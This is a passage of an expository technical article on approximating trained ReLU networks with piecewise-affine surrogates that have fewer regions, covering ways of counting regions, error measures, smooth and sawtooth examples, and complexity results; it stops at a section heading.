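# Approximating a trained neural network by a piecewise-affine function with few regions

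## Networks as piecewise-affine functions, and what a surrogate replaces

A neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) computes a piecewise-affine function. It divides its input space into finitely many regions, and on each region the output is a linear map of the input plus a constant. A trained network often has thousands of regions or more. A surrogate is a piecewise-affine model with fewer regions that replaces the network. This simplification usually introduces some error. The practical questions are how large the error is for a given reduction in regions, and whether it matters for the surrogate's purpose, which may be explaining the network, proving things about it, optimising over it or making it smaller.

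Researchers often write "piecewise linear" and "linear region" where "affine" would be more exact. An affine map has the form $x \mapsto Ax + c$, with a fixed matrix $A$ and vector $c$, and is linear only when $c = 0$.

### The affine map on one region

Each unit of a network applies a nonlinear activation function to its weighted input. The most common one, according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025), is the ReLU, $\max(0, t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, a network of any depth would be a single affine map, because a chain of affine maps is affine.

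A very small network shows what the ReLUs do. On the interval $[0,3]$, let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.2).$$

This network has one input and three hidden ReLUs. Up to $x=1$ only the first unit is on, and the slope is 1. Between 1 and 1.2 the second unit is also on and reduces the slope to 1/2. Beyond 1.2 the third unit reduces the slope to 0, so $f$ stays at 1.1.

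An activation pattern specifies which ReLUs are on and which are off for a given input. Here the patterns are on-off-off, on-on-off and on-on-on. The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region, and $f$ has three regions, on which its slope is 1, 0.5 and 0.

The same thing happens in a deep network, though it takes a little algebra to see it. Let the network have $L$ hidden layers, with weight matrices $W^{(l)}$ and bias vectors $b^{(l)}$. Starting from $h^{(0)} = x$, each hidden layer computes

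$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad h^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(l)}),$$

and the output is $W^{(L+1)}h^{(L)} + b^{(L+1)}$. Now pick an input and note which units are on. For each layer, build a diagonal matrix $D^{(l)}$ with a 1 on the diagonal for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then $h^{(l)} = D^{(l)}z^{(l)}$. The nonlinear step has become a matrix multiplication, and the matrix is the same for every input in the activation region. Substituting layer by layer gives

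$$N(x) = W^{(L+1)}D^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}\,x \;+\; b^{(L+1)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} W^{(L+1)}D^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(l+1)}D^{(l)}\,b^{(l)}.$$

The product multiplying $x$ is the region's slope matrix $A$, and the remaining terms sum to the constant $c$. Anyone with the weights can therefore compute the exact affine map around any input without fitting or sampling.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a case with two inputs $(x,y)$, no biases, and two hidden layers of three ReLUs each. Take the pattern in which the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. Both diagonal matrices are then $D = \mathrm{diag}(1,1,0)$, and the slope is

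$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\end{pmatrix} D \begin{pmatrix}-1&1&-1\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} D \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network therefore outputs $-x$ throughout this region. The pattern also determines where the region lies. The first layer's units match the pattern when $x>0$ and $y>0$, and the second layer adds the condition $y>x$, so the region is the wedge between the diagonal and the positive $y$-axis.

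The wedge is convex, as is every activation region. Given the pattern of the earlier layers, the input to each later unit is an affine function of $x$, so the condition that the unit is on (or off) is a single linear inequality, which defines a half-space. An activation region is the intersection of these half-spaces, one per hidden unit, and is therefore convex (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*).

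Each later layer subdivides the regions made by the layers before it. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy network that has two inputs and hidden layers of two and four ReLUs. The first layer cuts the square $[-1,1]^2$ along its diagonals into four triangles. The second layer divides the triangle where both first-layer units are on into 11 regions, and each of the two triangles where only one is on into 5. Where both are off, the second layer receives a constant input, so that triangle stays one region. The total is 22 regions, so only 22 of the 64 possible on/off patterns of six ReLUs occur in the square.

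Besides fully connected layers, Hein and colleagues include convolutional and residual layers, skip connections, and average and max pooling in the derivation. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number $\alpha$ instead of zeroing them, only changes the zeros in $D$ to $\alpha$. Softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, is not piecewise affine, so for a classifier the piecewise-affine function is the vector of scores before softmax. Large language models also apply softmax inside their attention layers, so the exact description does not extend to such a model as a whole.

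### Several ways to count regions

Activation regions depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. Suppose we add two units to $f$, $+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ and $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$. They cancel, so the function is unchanged. But the activation pattern now also switches at $x=2$, so the network has four activation regions instead of three.

An affine piece depends only on the function. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) gives the usual definition, a maximal connected set with non-empty interior on which the network is affine. The function $f$ has three affine pieces with or without the cancelling pair. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, complain that much of the literature conflates affine pieces with activation regions. They note that the counts can differ because an entire layer is off, which merges many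 activation regions into one piece, or because two neighbouring regions happen to have the same affine map. They prove that there are always at least as many activation regions as affine pieces, and that for generic weights the two numbers are very similar.

This distinction matters when counting how many regions a surrogate removes. Merging two activation regions that have the same affine map loses no accuracy, so a method that starts from a redundant network can greatly reduce the number of activation regions without approximating anything.

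The number of pieces in a piecewise-affine function depends on what counts as a piece. *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (Zanotti, 2025) gives a continuous function of two variables that has 8 pieces if each piece must be connected, 10 if each must also be convex, and 7 if pieces may be disconnected. Requiring convexity raises the count because some of the connected pieces are not convex and must be split. Only 7 are needed without connectedness because one affine formula applies in two separate places, which can then count as one piece. Adding shifted copies of the function makes these differences arbitrarily large. Any ReLU network that computes the original function has at least 10 activation regions, because activation regions are convex.

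Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use and proved that the resulting counts always rank in the same order. The table shows the counts for their six-unit network, which computes $\max(-y, \min(0,-x))$, and for Zanotti's function. The table merges two definitions that differ only in whether connected pieces are open or closed sets.

| What counts as one region | Six-unit network | Zanotti's function |
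|---|---|---|
| Activation region, including those with no area | 7 | depends on the network |
| Activation region with non-zero area | 5 | depends on the network, at least 10 |
| Convex piece (fewest possible) | 4 | 10 |
| Connected piece (affine piece) | 3 | 8 |
| Distinct affine function | 3 | 7 |

One of the regions of $f$ has no area. At $x=0$ the first unit outputs zero and counts as off, so the point 0 has its own pattern. Most authors exclude such regions.

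The number of pieces in a function can depend on whether pieces are defined as open or closed sets. Zanotti (2025), in *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions*, gives a function that equals $-x$ on two separate areas and on a line segment that connects them through a third piece. The function needs four pieces if they are closed, because the segment can join the two areas into one piece, and five if they are open. The same paper shows that a function of $d$ variables built from $n$ distinct affine functions needs at most on the order of $n^{d+1}$ convex pieces, and that some functions come close to this bound. With many inputs, the regions where each affine formula applies can therefore be very complicated even when there are few formulas.

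The number of regions also depends on the domain. Over the whole real line, $f$ has one more region, to the left of zero, where it is flat. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) count only regions inside a stated domain of interest in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, while Sudjianto and colleagues count only regions that contain at least one training example. Two published counts for the same network can therefore differ by a lot and both be correct.

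Exact counts are also hard to compute. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the network's size unless a widely held conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. For all but small networks, a reported count is probably an estimate, a bound, or a count over a slice of the input space.

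"Region count", used without qualification, will mean the number of activation regions in the domain under study, slivers excluded.

### Surrogates and their errors

Now replace $f$ on $[0,3]$ by

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.1).$$

This surrogate has two ReLUs and two regions. It rises with slope 1 until $x=1.1$ and is flat after that. It omits the short middle region of $f$, where the slope is 0.5. The two functions are equal outside the interval from 1 to 1.2. Inside it, $g$ is larger than $f$, and the difference grows from 0 to 0.05 at $x=1.1$, then shrinks back to 0.

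The worst-case error is the largest difference anywhere in the domain, here 0.05. The average absolute error is the area between the two graphs divided by the length of the domain. The region between the graphs is a triangle of base 0.2 and height 0.05, so its area is 0.005, and dividing by the domain's length of 3 gives about 0.0017. *Optimal breakpoint selection method for piecewise linear approximation* (2024) treats the maximum gap and the total area as alternative criteria, chosen according to need.

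A surrogate with a smaller worst-case error can have a larger average error. Lowering $g$ by 0.025 everywhere halves the worst-case error, because the difference from $f$ then runs between $-0.025$ and $+0.025$. But the average error rises to about 0.024, more than fourteen times what it was, because the surrogate is now slightly wrong almost everywhere.

The average also depends on where the inputs fall. The figure of 0.0017 assumes they are spread evenly over $[0,3]$. If they were spread evenly over $[1,1.2]$ instead, the average error of $g$ would be 0.025. The worst-case error doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, but the domain must be stated, and finding the error requires checking the whole domain rather than a sample.

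Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's, whether or not the network is right. Task accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true answers. The distinction dates to at least 1995, when Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, approximated small trained networks by decision trees. They measured accuracy as the percentage of test examples classified correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the tree and its network gave the same class.

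For numerical outputs a common measure of fidelity is the share of the network's variance that the surrogate reproduces. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses it for the best single affine surrogate and calls the result the linearity score:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The formula also applies to surrogates with more pieces. With inputs spread evenly over $[0,3]$, it gives about 0.66 for the best straight line through the example $f$ and 0.9995 for the two-piece $g$. The score for $g$ is nearly perfect even though $g$ has an error of 0.05 at $x=1.1$.

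High fidelity does not imply high task accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose the quantity that $f$ was trained to predict is $\min(x, 1.1)$, which equals $g$ on $[0,3]$. The surrogate would then match the task perfectly but the network only imperfectly. It would serve someone who wants good predictions, but it would give the wrong answer to an auditor trying to find out what the deployed network does near $x=1.1$.

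### The trade-off

With an error measure and a way of counting, the aim takes one of two forms. Fix a budget of $k$ regions and find the surrogate with the least error, or fix a tolerance $\delta$ and find the surrogate with the fewest regions. For worst-case error on a domain $\mathcal{D}$, writing $R(g)$ for the region count of $g$, these are

$$\min_{R(g)\,\le\, k}\;\max_{x\in \mathcal{D}}|f(x)-g(x)| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_g\; R(g)\ \text{ subject to }\ |f(x)-g(x)|\le\delta\ \text{ for all } x\in \mathcal{D}.$$

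In the example, the smallest worst-case error is 0.33 with one affine piece, about 0.023 with two, and zero with three. The two-piece fit reaches 0.023 only if both pieces are tilted and shifted slightly compared with $g$. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore requires two pieces, and a tolerance of 0.02 requires all three. Nearly all the improvement comes from the first break. One hopes to find the same in a real network, with a few bends that account for most of the shape and many small ones that contribute little.

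In the optimisation literature, the fixed-tolerance version is called the Corridor Fitting Problem (Duguet, Ngueveu and Lamothe, 2026, *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions*). The task is to find the piecewise-linear function with the fewest pieces whose graph stays between a lower boundary $l(x)$ and an upper boundary $u(x)$. Setting the boundaries to $f(x)-\delta$ and $f(x)+\delta$ gives the problem above. Setting them to $(1-\epsilon)f(x)$ and $(1+\epsilon)f(x)$, for a positive $f$, limits the relative error instead. The problem is hard because the corridor condition applies at infinitely many points. The paper's definition also lets the approximating function jump at the border between two pieces. A surrogate of this kind may therefore have fewer pieces than any continuous one, but it may also have jumps, which a ReLU network's function cannot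 have.

Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, approximate networks that are not piecewise affine because their activation functions are smooth and curved. They replace each activation function with a piecewise-affine one and distribute a fixed total number of pieces among the units to minimise a bound on the worst-case error of the whole network. This total counts the pieces inside individual units, and the number of regions they produce in the input space is usually much larger.

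### Why anyone wants fewer regions

One reason to use a surrogate with few regions is to make the model easier to interpret. Inside an activation region the network is an ordinary linear model, with one coefficient per input, and Sudjianto and colleagues use these coefficients to explain predictions. A person can compare a handful of such models, but not thousands. For this purpose a small average error may be good enough, provided the reader remembers that the coefficients belong to the surrogate rather than the original network.

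Verification means proving that a network's output satisfies some property for every input in a domain. Schwartz and colleagues work on range analysis, a form of verification that finds an interval guaranteed to contain every possible output. The proof takes less computation when the surrogate has fewer pieces. Because the property must hold for every input, a proof about the surrogate carries over to the network only with a bound on the worst-case error, not just the average error.

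Optimising over a network means searching for the input that makes its output best. Plate and colleagues describe the case of chemical engineering, where ReLU networks stand in for complicated processes inside a larger planning problem. The standard approach writes the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take the second unit of $f$, with input $t = x-1$, which lies between $-1$ and $2$ on the domain. Let $y$ stand for the unit's output and let $s$ be a switch that is either 0 or 1, and require

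$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge t,\qquad y\le t+(1-s),\qquad y\le 2s.$$

If $s=1$, the second and third conditions force $y=t$. If $s=0$, the first and last force $y=0$. So four linear inequalities and one switch reproduce the ReLU exactly. A unit that is always on or always off over the domain, called a stable neuron, needs no switch. The first unit of $f$ is stable on $[0,3]$ (at $x=0$ its output is zero either way), so $f$ needs two switches and $g$ needs one. The difference is trivial here, but Plate and colleagues note that solving time typically grows exponentially with the number of switches. Region count matters because each activation region corresponds to one setting of the switches that some input can produce. The two switches of $f$ have four settings, but only three are possible because the third unit cannot be on while the second is off.

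How much surrogate error is acceptable in an optimisation problem depends on where the surrogate appears. Duguet and colleagues point out that if it replaces only the objective, and its worst-case error is at most $\delta$, then the optimal value changes by at most $\delta$. If it appears in a constraint, even a small error can make the proposed solution infeasible.

The last reason is to shrink the network so that it takes less storage or computation. Among the open uses of polyhedral methods, Huchette and colleagues list finding a smaller network that computes exactly the same function. Allowing some error makes more networks acceptable, such as $g$, which has two ReLUs where $f$ has three. However, fewer regions do not guarantee a smaller model. A surrogate stored as a list of regions needs a full set of coefficients for every affine map and a description of every boundary, and with many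 inputs these can take more space than the original network's weights.

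## How many regions a given accuracy requires

The number of regions a surrogate needs depends far more on the shape of the network's function than on how many regions the network has. For example, two networks with one input can each have 1,024 affine pieces on $[0,1]$ and no more than 30 hidden neurons. If one closely follows the curve $x^2$, a surrogate with 12 pieces matches it to within 0.001. If the other computes a sawtooth, no surrogate with 512 or fewer pieces approximates it better than a constant does.

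### Smooth functions

We start with $x^2$ itself. We divide $[0,1]$ into $n$ equal intervals and interpolate on each one with the straight line that meets the curve at both ends. On an interval of length $h$, the line lies above the curve, and the gap is widest at the midpoint, where it is $h^2/4$. Since $h = 1/n$, the worst-case error is $1/(4n^2)$. As with $g$ earlier, lowering the surrogate by half the largest gap halves the worst-case error, to $1/(8n^2)$.

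No surrogate with $n$ pieces does better, and a test with three points proves it. Let $a$ be any affine function and let $e(x) = x^2 - a(x)$ be its error. Take an interval of length $h$ with ends $u$ and $v$ and midpoint $m$. The value of $a$ at the midpoint is the average of its values at the ends, so $a$ cancels in

$$e(u) - 2e(m) + e(v) = \frac{h^2}{2}.$$

The left side cannot exceed four times the largest error, so the largest error is at least $h^2/8$. If $n$ pieces cover $[0,1]$, at least one has length $1/n$ or more, and the largest error on that piece is at least $1/(8n^2)$. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore requires 12 pieces, and a tolerance of 0.00001 requires 112. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 requires about ten times as many pieces.

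Other smooth functions behave the same way. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, state the general theorem. If $f$ has three continuous derivatives on an interval and is not affine, there is a constant $C>0$ such that every continuous piecewise-affine function with at most $p$ pieces has a worst-case error above $C/p^2$. The proof, which they leave as an exercise, works piece by piece. On a short interval $f$ is almost a parabola, and the best affine fit has an error of about $h^2|f''|/16$. A tolerance $\varepsilon$ thus limits the length of a piece to about $4\sqrt{\varepsilon/|f''|}$. Adding up the pieces gives, for small $\varepsilon$,

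$$p \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{4\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\int \sqrt{|f''(x)|}\,dx.$$

Pieces must be short where the function bends sharply and can be long where it is nearly straight. For $x^2$, the formula gives $1/\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$ pieces, which matches the exact answer. That answer allows jumps between pieces, so jumps do not improve the rate.

The textbook's theorem adds that $C$ depends only on the integral of $\sqrt{|f''|}$, which cannot hold for every $p$. The functions $\sin(2\pi kx)/(2\pi k)^2$ have the same integral for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, but their height shrinks towards zero, so a single flat piece approximates them to any given accuracy once $k is large enough. The exercise proves only that the bound holds with a $C$ that may depend on $f$. The difference matters for surrogates because small wiggles require no extra pieces until the tolerance is smaller than the wiggles.

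A ReLU network is not smooth, and a surrogate with as many pieces as the network can match it exactly. But if the network stays within $\eta$ of a smooth function $f$, any surrogate's error against the network differs from its error against $f$ by at most $\eta$. For tolerances well above $\eta$, approximating the network therefore takes about as many pieces as approximating $f$.

Petersen and Zech present a network of this kind, which Yarotsky devised in 2016. It has ten hidden layers of at most three neurons and interpolates $x^2$ on 1,024 equal pieces, so it differs from $x^2$ by less than 0.00000024. A piecewise-affine function needs only 12 pieces to approximate the network to within 0.001, the same number as for $x^2$ and almost 99% fewer than the network has.

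### More inputs

With several inputs the number of regions rises much faster. Take the sum of squares $x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2$ on the unit cube. If two points $x$ and $y$ lie in the same convex region, so does their midpoint, and the three-point test gives $|x-y|^2/2 \le 4\varepsilon$. No region can be wider than $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$. Of all shapes with a given greatest width the ball has the largest volume, so the number of regions is at least

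$$\frac{1}{V_d\,(2\varepsilon)^{d/2}},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The limit applies to every ReLU surrogate, because activation regions are convex. In the other direction, approximating each $x_i^2$ separately with $n$ pieces divides the cube into $n^d$ boxes and gives an error of $d/(8n^2)$. Both counts grow like $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$. The table shows them for a tolerance of 0.01.

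| Inputs | Regions needed, at least | Boxes that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,359 | 32,768 |
| 10 | about 123 million | about 62 billion |

At this rate, a hundredfold cut in the error multiplies the number of regions by $10^d$, which for ten inputs is ten billion.

The sum of squares needs so many regions because it bends equally in every direction. A function such as $(w\cdot x)^2$, with a fixed vector $w$, bends in only one direction however many inputs it has. Parallel slabs are enough to approximate it, and their number grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$, as for one input. A network with hundreds of inputs may therefore need few regions if its output bends in only a few directions, but we cannot tell whether it does from the number of inputs.

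### The sawtooth

For the opposite extreme, let

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12).$$

On $[0,1]$ this function has one tooth: it rises from 0 to 1 at $x=1/2$ and falls back to 0. In $T(T(x))$, the inner $T(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, so the outer $T$ traces a complete tooth. As $x$ goes from 1/2 to 1, $T(x)$ falls back to 0, and the outer $T$ traces a second tooth. Each further composition doubles the number of teeth. The $k$-fold composition $T^k$ has $2^{k-1}$ teeth and $2^k$ affine pieces, and its network has only $2k$ neurons, two in each of $k$ hidden layers.

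The construction comes from *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015), and *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) generalises it. The teeth need not be symmetric or straight-sided. Composing a function with $s$ full-height teeth and one with $t$ full-height teeth gives a function with $2st$ teeth.

At the $2^k+1$ points $0, 1/2^k, 2/2^k, \dots, 1$ the sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1. Suppose one affine piece of a surrogate covers three of these points in a row. The sawtooth's values there are 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1, and the three-point test gives errors that satisfy

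$$|e_1 - 2e_2 + e_3| = 2,$$

so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A surrogate with $2^{k-1}$ pieces or fewer cannot avoid this. There are more than twice as many points as pieces, so some piece must cover three. Its worst-case error is at least 1/2, and the constant 1/2 already achieves that. For $k=10$ the network has 20 neurons and 1,024 pieces, and a surrogate with 512 pieces is no better in the worst case than a surrogate with one.

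Switching to average error does not help much. Over a whole tooth, the best affine fit is the constant 1/2, with an average absolute error of 1/4. Each break between pieces can interrupt at most one tooth, so a surrogate with $p$ pieces has an average error of at least

$$\frac14\left(1-\frac{p-1}{2^{k-1}}\right).$$

With $k=10$ and 128 pieces this is about 0.19. Telgarsky's own lower bounds also use averages. The 2015 paper proves that a function with $t$ affine pieces misclassifies at least a fraction $(n-4t)/(3n)$ of $n$ points in a row with alternating labels. For 1,024 points and 64 pieces, this fraction is a quarter. The 2016 theorem compares deep networks with shallower ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates it for a target that is a sawtooth with $L^2+2$ compositions, on which a shallower network has an average error of at least 1/32 even if its number of units is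 exponential in $L$.

The two networks at the start of this section have the same building blocks. The one that follows $x^2$ computes

$$x - \sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{T^j(x)}{4^j}.$$

Its finest sawtooth has 1,024 pieces but a height of less than a millionth, whereas the pure sawtooth $T^{10}$ has the same number of pieces and a height of 1. General bounds cover both networks, so they leave a very wide range. Where a particular trained network lies in that range depends on the size of its bends as well as their number, so the bounds cannot determine it.

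If the slope of a one-input network never exceeds $S$ in magnitude on $[0,1]$, interpolation with $p$ equal pieces has an error of at most $S/(2p)$. A tolerance $\varepsilon$ therefore requires at most $S/(2\varepsilon)$ pieces, rounded up, no matter how many regions the network has. For example, 100 pieces are always enough for a slope limit of 10 and a tolerance of 0.05. The sawtooth can require more pieces as $k$ grows only because its slope, $2^k$, grows too.

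Steep slopes require large weights. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network's size by a norm of its weights instead of its number of neurons, and proves that the norm needed to represent $T^k$ grows exponentially with $k$ at any depth. Shrinking each tooth does not avoid this growth, because if $a$ is at most 1/2, composing $aT$ with itself $k$ times gives $a(2a)^{k-1}T$, which is a single low tooth. A network with a small norm therefore cannot contain a tall sawtooth with many teeth, which is some reason to expect trained networks to be easier to simplify than the worst case.

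### How many regions networks have

For one hidden layer the largest possible region count has an exact formula. With $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs it is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i},$$

as Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network*, explain. Each neuron contributes one straight cut through the input space, and the formula counts the parts that $n$ cuts in general position produce. For two inputs and 96 neurons it gives 4,657.

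Deeper networks can have many more regions because each layer divides the regions formed by the layers before it. If the same 96 neurons are arranged in three layers of 32, each layer splits an existing region with at most 32 lines, making at most $1+32+496 = 529$ parts. Three layers therefore produce at most $529^3$ regions, or about 148 million.

Petersen and Zech explain the effect of depth by comparing sums of functions with compositions. In one variable, the sum of two functions with $p$ and $q$ pieces has at most $p+q-1$ pieces, while their composition can have $pq$. A network with $L$ hidden layers of width $w$ thus has at most $(2w)^L$ pieces along a line. By the $C/p^2$ theorem, its error on a smooth, curved function is then at least of order $(2w)^{-2L}$.

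In practice, networks have far fewer regions than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick trained a network of three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random points in the plane with random binary labels, a task for which more regions should help. The network started with about 4,600 regions, roughly what one hidden layer of 96 neurons would have. Over 2,000 epochs of training, the count rose by only a small factor, though it rose more when there was more to memorise. They also trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and counted regions in planes through the origin and two training images. These counts began near half the square of the number of neurons, then dipped slightly and recovered over 20 epochs.

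A neuron creates a new boundary wherever its input crosses its threshold. For a neuron to create many boundaries along a line, its input must swing back and forth across that one level many times. The sawtooth does this because its slopes and thresholds fit together exactly in every layer. With random thresholds and moderate slopes, a neuron usually crosses its threshold only a few times. Hanin and Rolnick turn this into a bound for networks with random weights and biases. For $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs, with $N \ge d$, the average number of regions in a large enough cube is at most

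$$\frac{(cN)^d}{d!}$$

per unit of volume. The constant $c$ depends on how steep the neurons' inputs are and how concentrated the biases are, and depth appears only through its effect on $c$. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), has the version for a line, where the average count is proportional to the number of neurons times the length of the line. Petersen and Zech illustrate the result with two random networks that have two inputs. One has two layers of ten neurons and 114 regions, and the other has five layers of five neurons and 110 regions.

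The bound has two limitations. Nothing guarantees that $c$ stays moderate during training, although the experiments suggest that it usually does. And when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound becomes $2^N$, the number of all conceivable activation patterns, and is therefore uninformative. This happens for a network of 96 neurons on MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels and the bound is about $8\times10^{28}$. The small region counts for MNIST cover only lines and planes, and the total over the whole input space could be enormous.

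The low counts also depend on the usual way of initialising and training networks. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes networks four neurons wide whose weights obey a special parameterisation. A network with $d$ layers starts with $2^d$ regions, which a pretraining stage preserves. Counts can also fall during ordinary training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) discusses experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the training data dropped sharply late in training, while the networks became more robust to adversarial inputs. Networks that undergo this drop tend to be nearly piecewise constant. That would suit a surrogate with few regions near the data, but it doesn't show what happens elsewhere.

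Even an exact count of regions can overstate a function's complexity. Takai and colleagues compare ordinary networks with one hidden layer to permutation-invariant networks, whose output doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. The invariant networks can represent far fewer functions, yet the maximum number of regions grows as the same power of the number of neurons for both kinds, because many of the invariant networks' regions are mirror images of each other.

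### From pieces to neurons

A continuous surrogate with few pieces can also be represented by a fairly small ReLU network. With one input, each break takes one ReLU, so a continuous function with $p$ pieces on an interval needs at most $p$ neurons in a single hidden layer. For more inputs, *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (Chen, Garudadri and Rao, 2022) proves that a continuous function with $q$ convex pieces needs at most on the order of $q^2$ hidden neurons, in at most $2\lceil\log_2 q\rceil$ hidden layers. Neither bound depends on the number of inputs. Earlier bounds on the number of neurons grew either exponentially with $q$ or as a power of $q$ whose exponent increased with the number of inputs.

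The construction uses the fact that any continuous piecewise-affine function with $q$ pieces is a maximum of minimums of its affine functions. A few ReLUs can compute the larger or smaller of two numbers, so repeated pairwise comparisons find the maximum or minimum of $q$ numbers in about $\log_2 q$ rounds. An algorithm finds the network in polynomial time. For 100 pieces, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39,867 hidden neurons in 14 hidden layers, though many functions with 100 pieces need far fewer. If the pieces share only $k$ distinct affine functions, the bound falls to the order of $kq$.

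The converse is false, because a function with a huge number of pieces may need very few neurons. The sawtooth is one example. Another is the surrogate for the sum of ten squares, which has 62 billion boxes but only one hidden layer of 120 ReLUs, 12 for each input.

Removing regions can therefore make a network larger. The network that follows $x^2$ has at most 30 neurons and 1,024 pieces. A surrogate within a millionth of it needs at least 318 pieces, fewer than a third as many. But with one hidden layer, the surrogate would need more than 300 neurons, over ten times as many as the original. For someone who wants a smaller network, the number of neurons or weights is a more useful measure than the number of regions.

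### The difficulty of finding the smallest surrogate

Stargalla and colleagues prove their hardness results by encoding logical formulas as networks. For a formula in $n$ true-or-false variables, they construct a network with $n$ inputs and two hidden layers. If no assignment of the variables satisfies the formula, the network's output is zero everywhere. If some assignment does, the output has a bump of height $1/(n+1)$ at the corresponding corner of the cube. The network therefore has more than one affine piece exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is the standard NP-hard problem, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

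With three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to approximate the number of affine pieces even to within a factor of about $2^n$. Checking whether two networks compute the same function takes polynomial time if they have one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete with two or more, about as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

The same construction shows that minimizing the number of pieces is hard even for approximate surrogates. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the network's output has a bump. The three-point test, applied to the top of the bump and a point on each side where the output is zero, shows that any single affine function has an error of at least $1/(2(n+1))$, half the bump's height. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the zero function has no error. So for any tolerance below $1/(2(n+1))$, it is NP-hard to decide whether one piece is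 enough, and hence to find the smallest number of pieces.

Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, counts neurons instead of regions. Finding the fewest hidden neurons with which a two-hidden-layer network can approximate a given network within a tolerance is NP-hard for any fixed number of inputs, even one. The proof turns a Boolean formula in $n$ variables into a target network. This network doubles its input at every step, much as the sawtooth does, and reads off the binary digits of $x$ as the variables' truth values, which lets it encode all $2^n$ assignments in the interval $[0,1]$ if it is deep. If no assignment satisfies the formula, a network with no hidden neurons approximates the target within the tolerance. Otherwise the approximation needs at least $d+2$ neurons, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

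Lee's theorem concerns the total error over the whole input space, not the worst-case error on a bounded domain. The figure of $d+2$ depends on this, because a non-zero network with fewer neurons has infinite total error. The tolerance is also tiny, $2^{-(n+d+3)}$.

In both constructions, the hard part is finding out whether a narrow bump exists somewhere. Arranging the pieces can be easy by comparison. If we have a list of all the pieces of a function of one variable, and the approximation may have jumps, we can use the fewest pieces by extending each piece of the approximation as far as the tolerance allows before starting the next. A deep network doesn't come with such a list, and the list may be exponentially long.

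These results concern the hardest networks, and a trained network may be much easier. Any surrogate that someone builds and checks gives an upper limit on the number of regions that the network needs. The three-point test gives a lower limit. Pick a line through the input space and look along it for non-overlapping triples of equally spaced points at which the network's outputs satisfy

$$|N(u)-2N(m)+N(v)| > 4\varepsilon.$$

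A surrogate within $\varepsilon$ of the network cannot have all three points of such a triple in one convex region, so it needs at least $m'+1$ regions if there are $m'$ such triples. The test uses only the network's outputs at the chosen points. It can miss bends between those points or away from the line, so the number of regions needed may be much higher.

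## How much the regions of a trained network differ

A network with thousands of regions can be approximated by a function with few regions if many of the network's regions have nearly the same affine map. Measurements on image classifiers suggest that neighbouring regions often do, and that they are more alike in very wide networks. There is less evidence about distant regions, and the evidence about language models is mostly indirect.

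### What changes at a boundary

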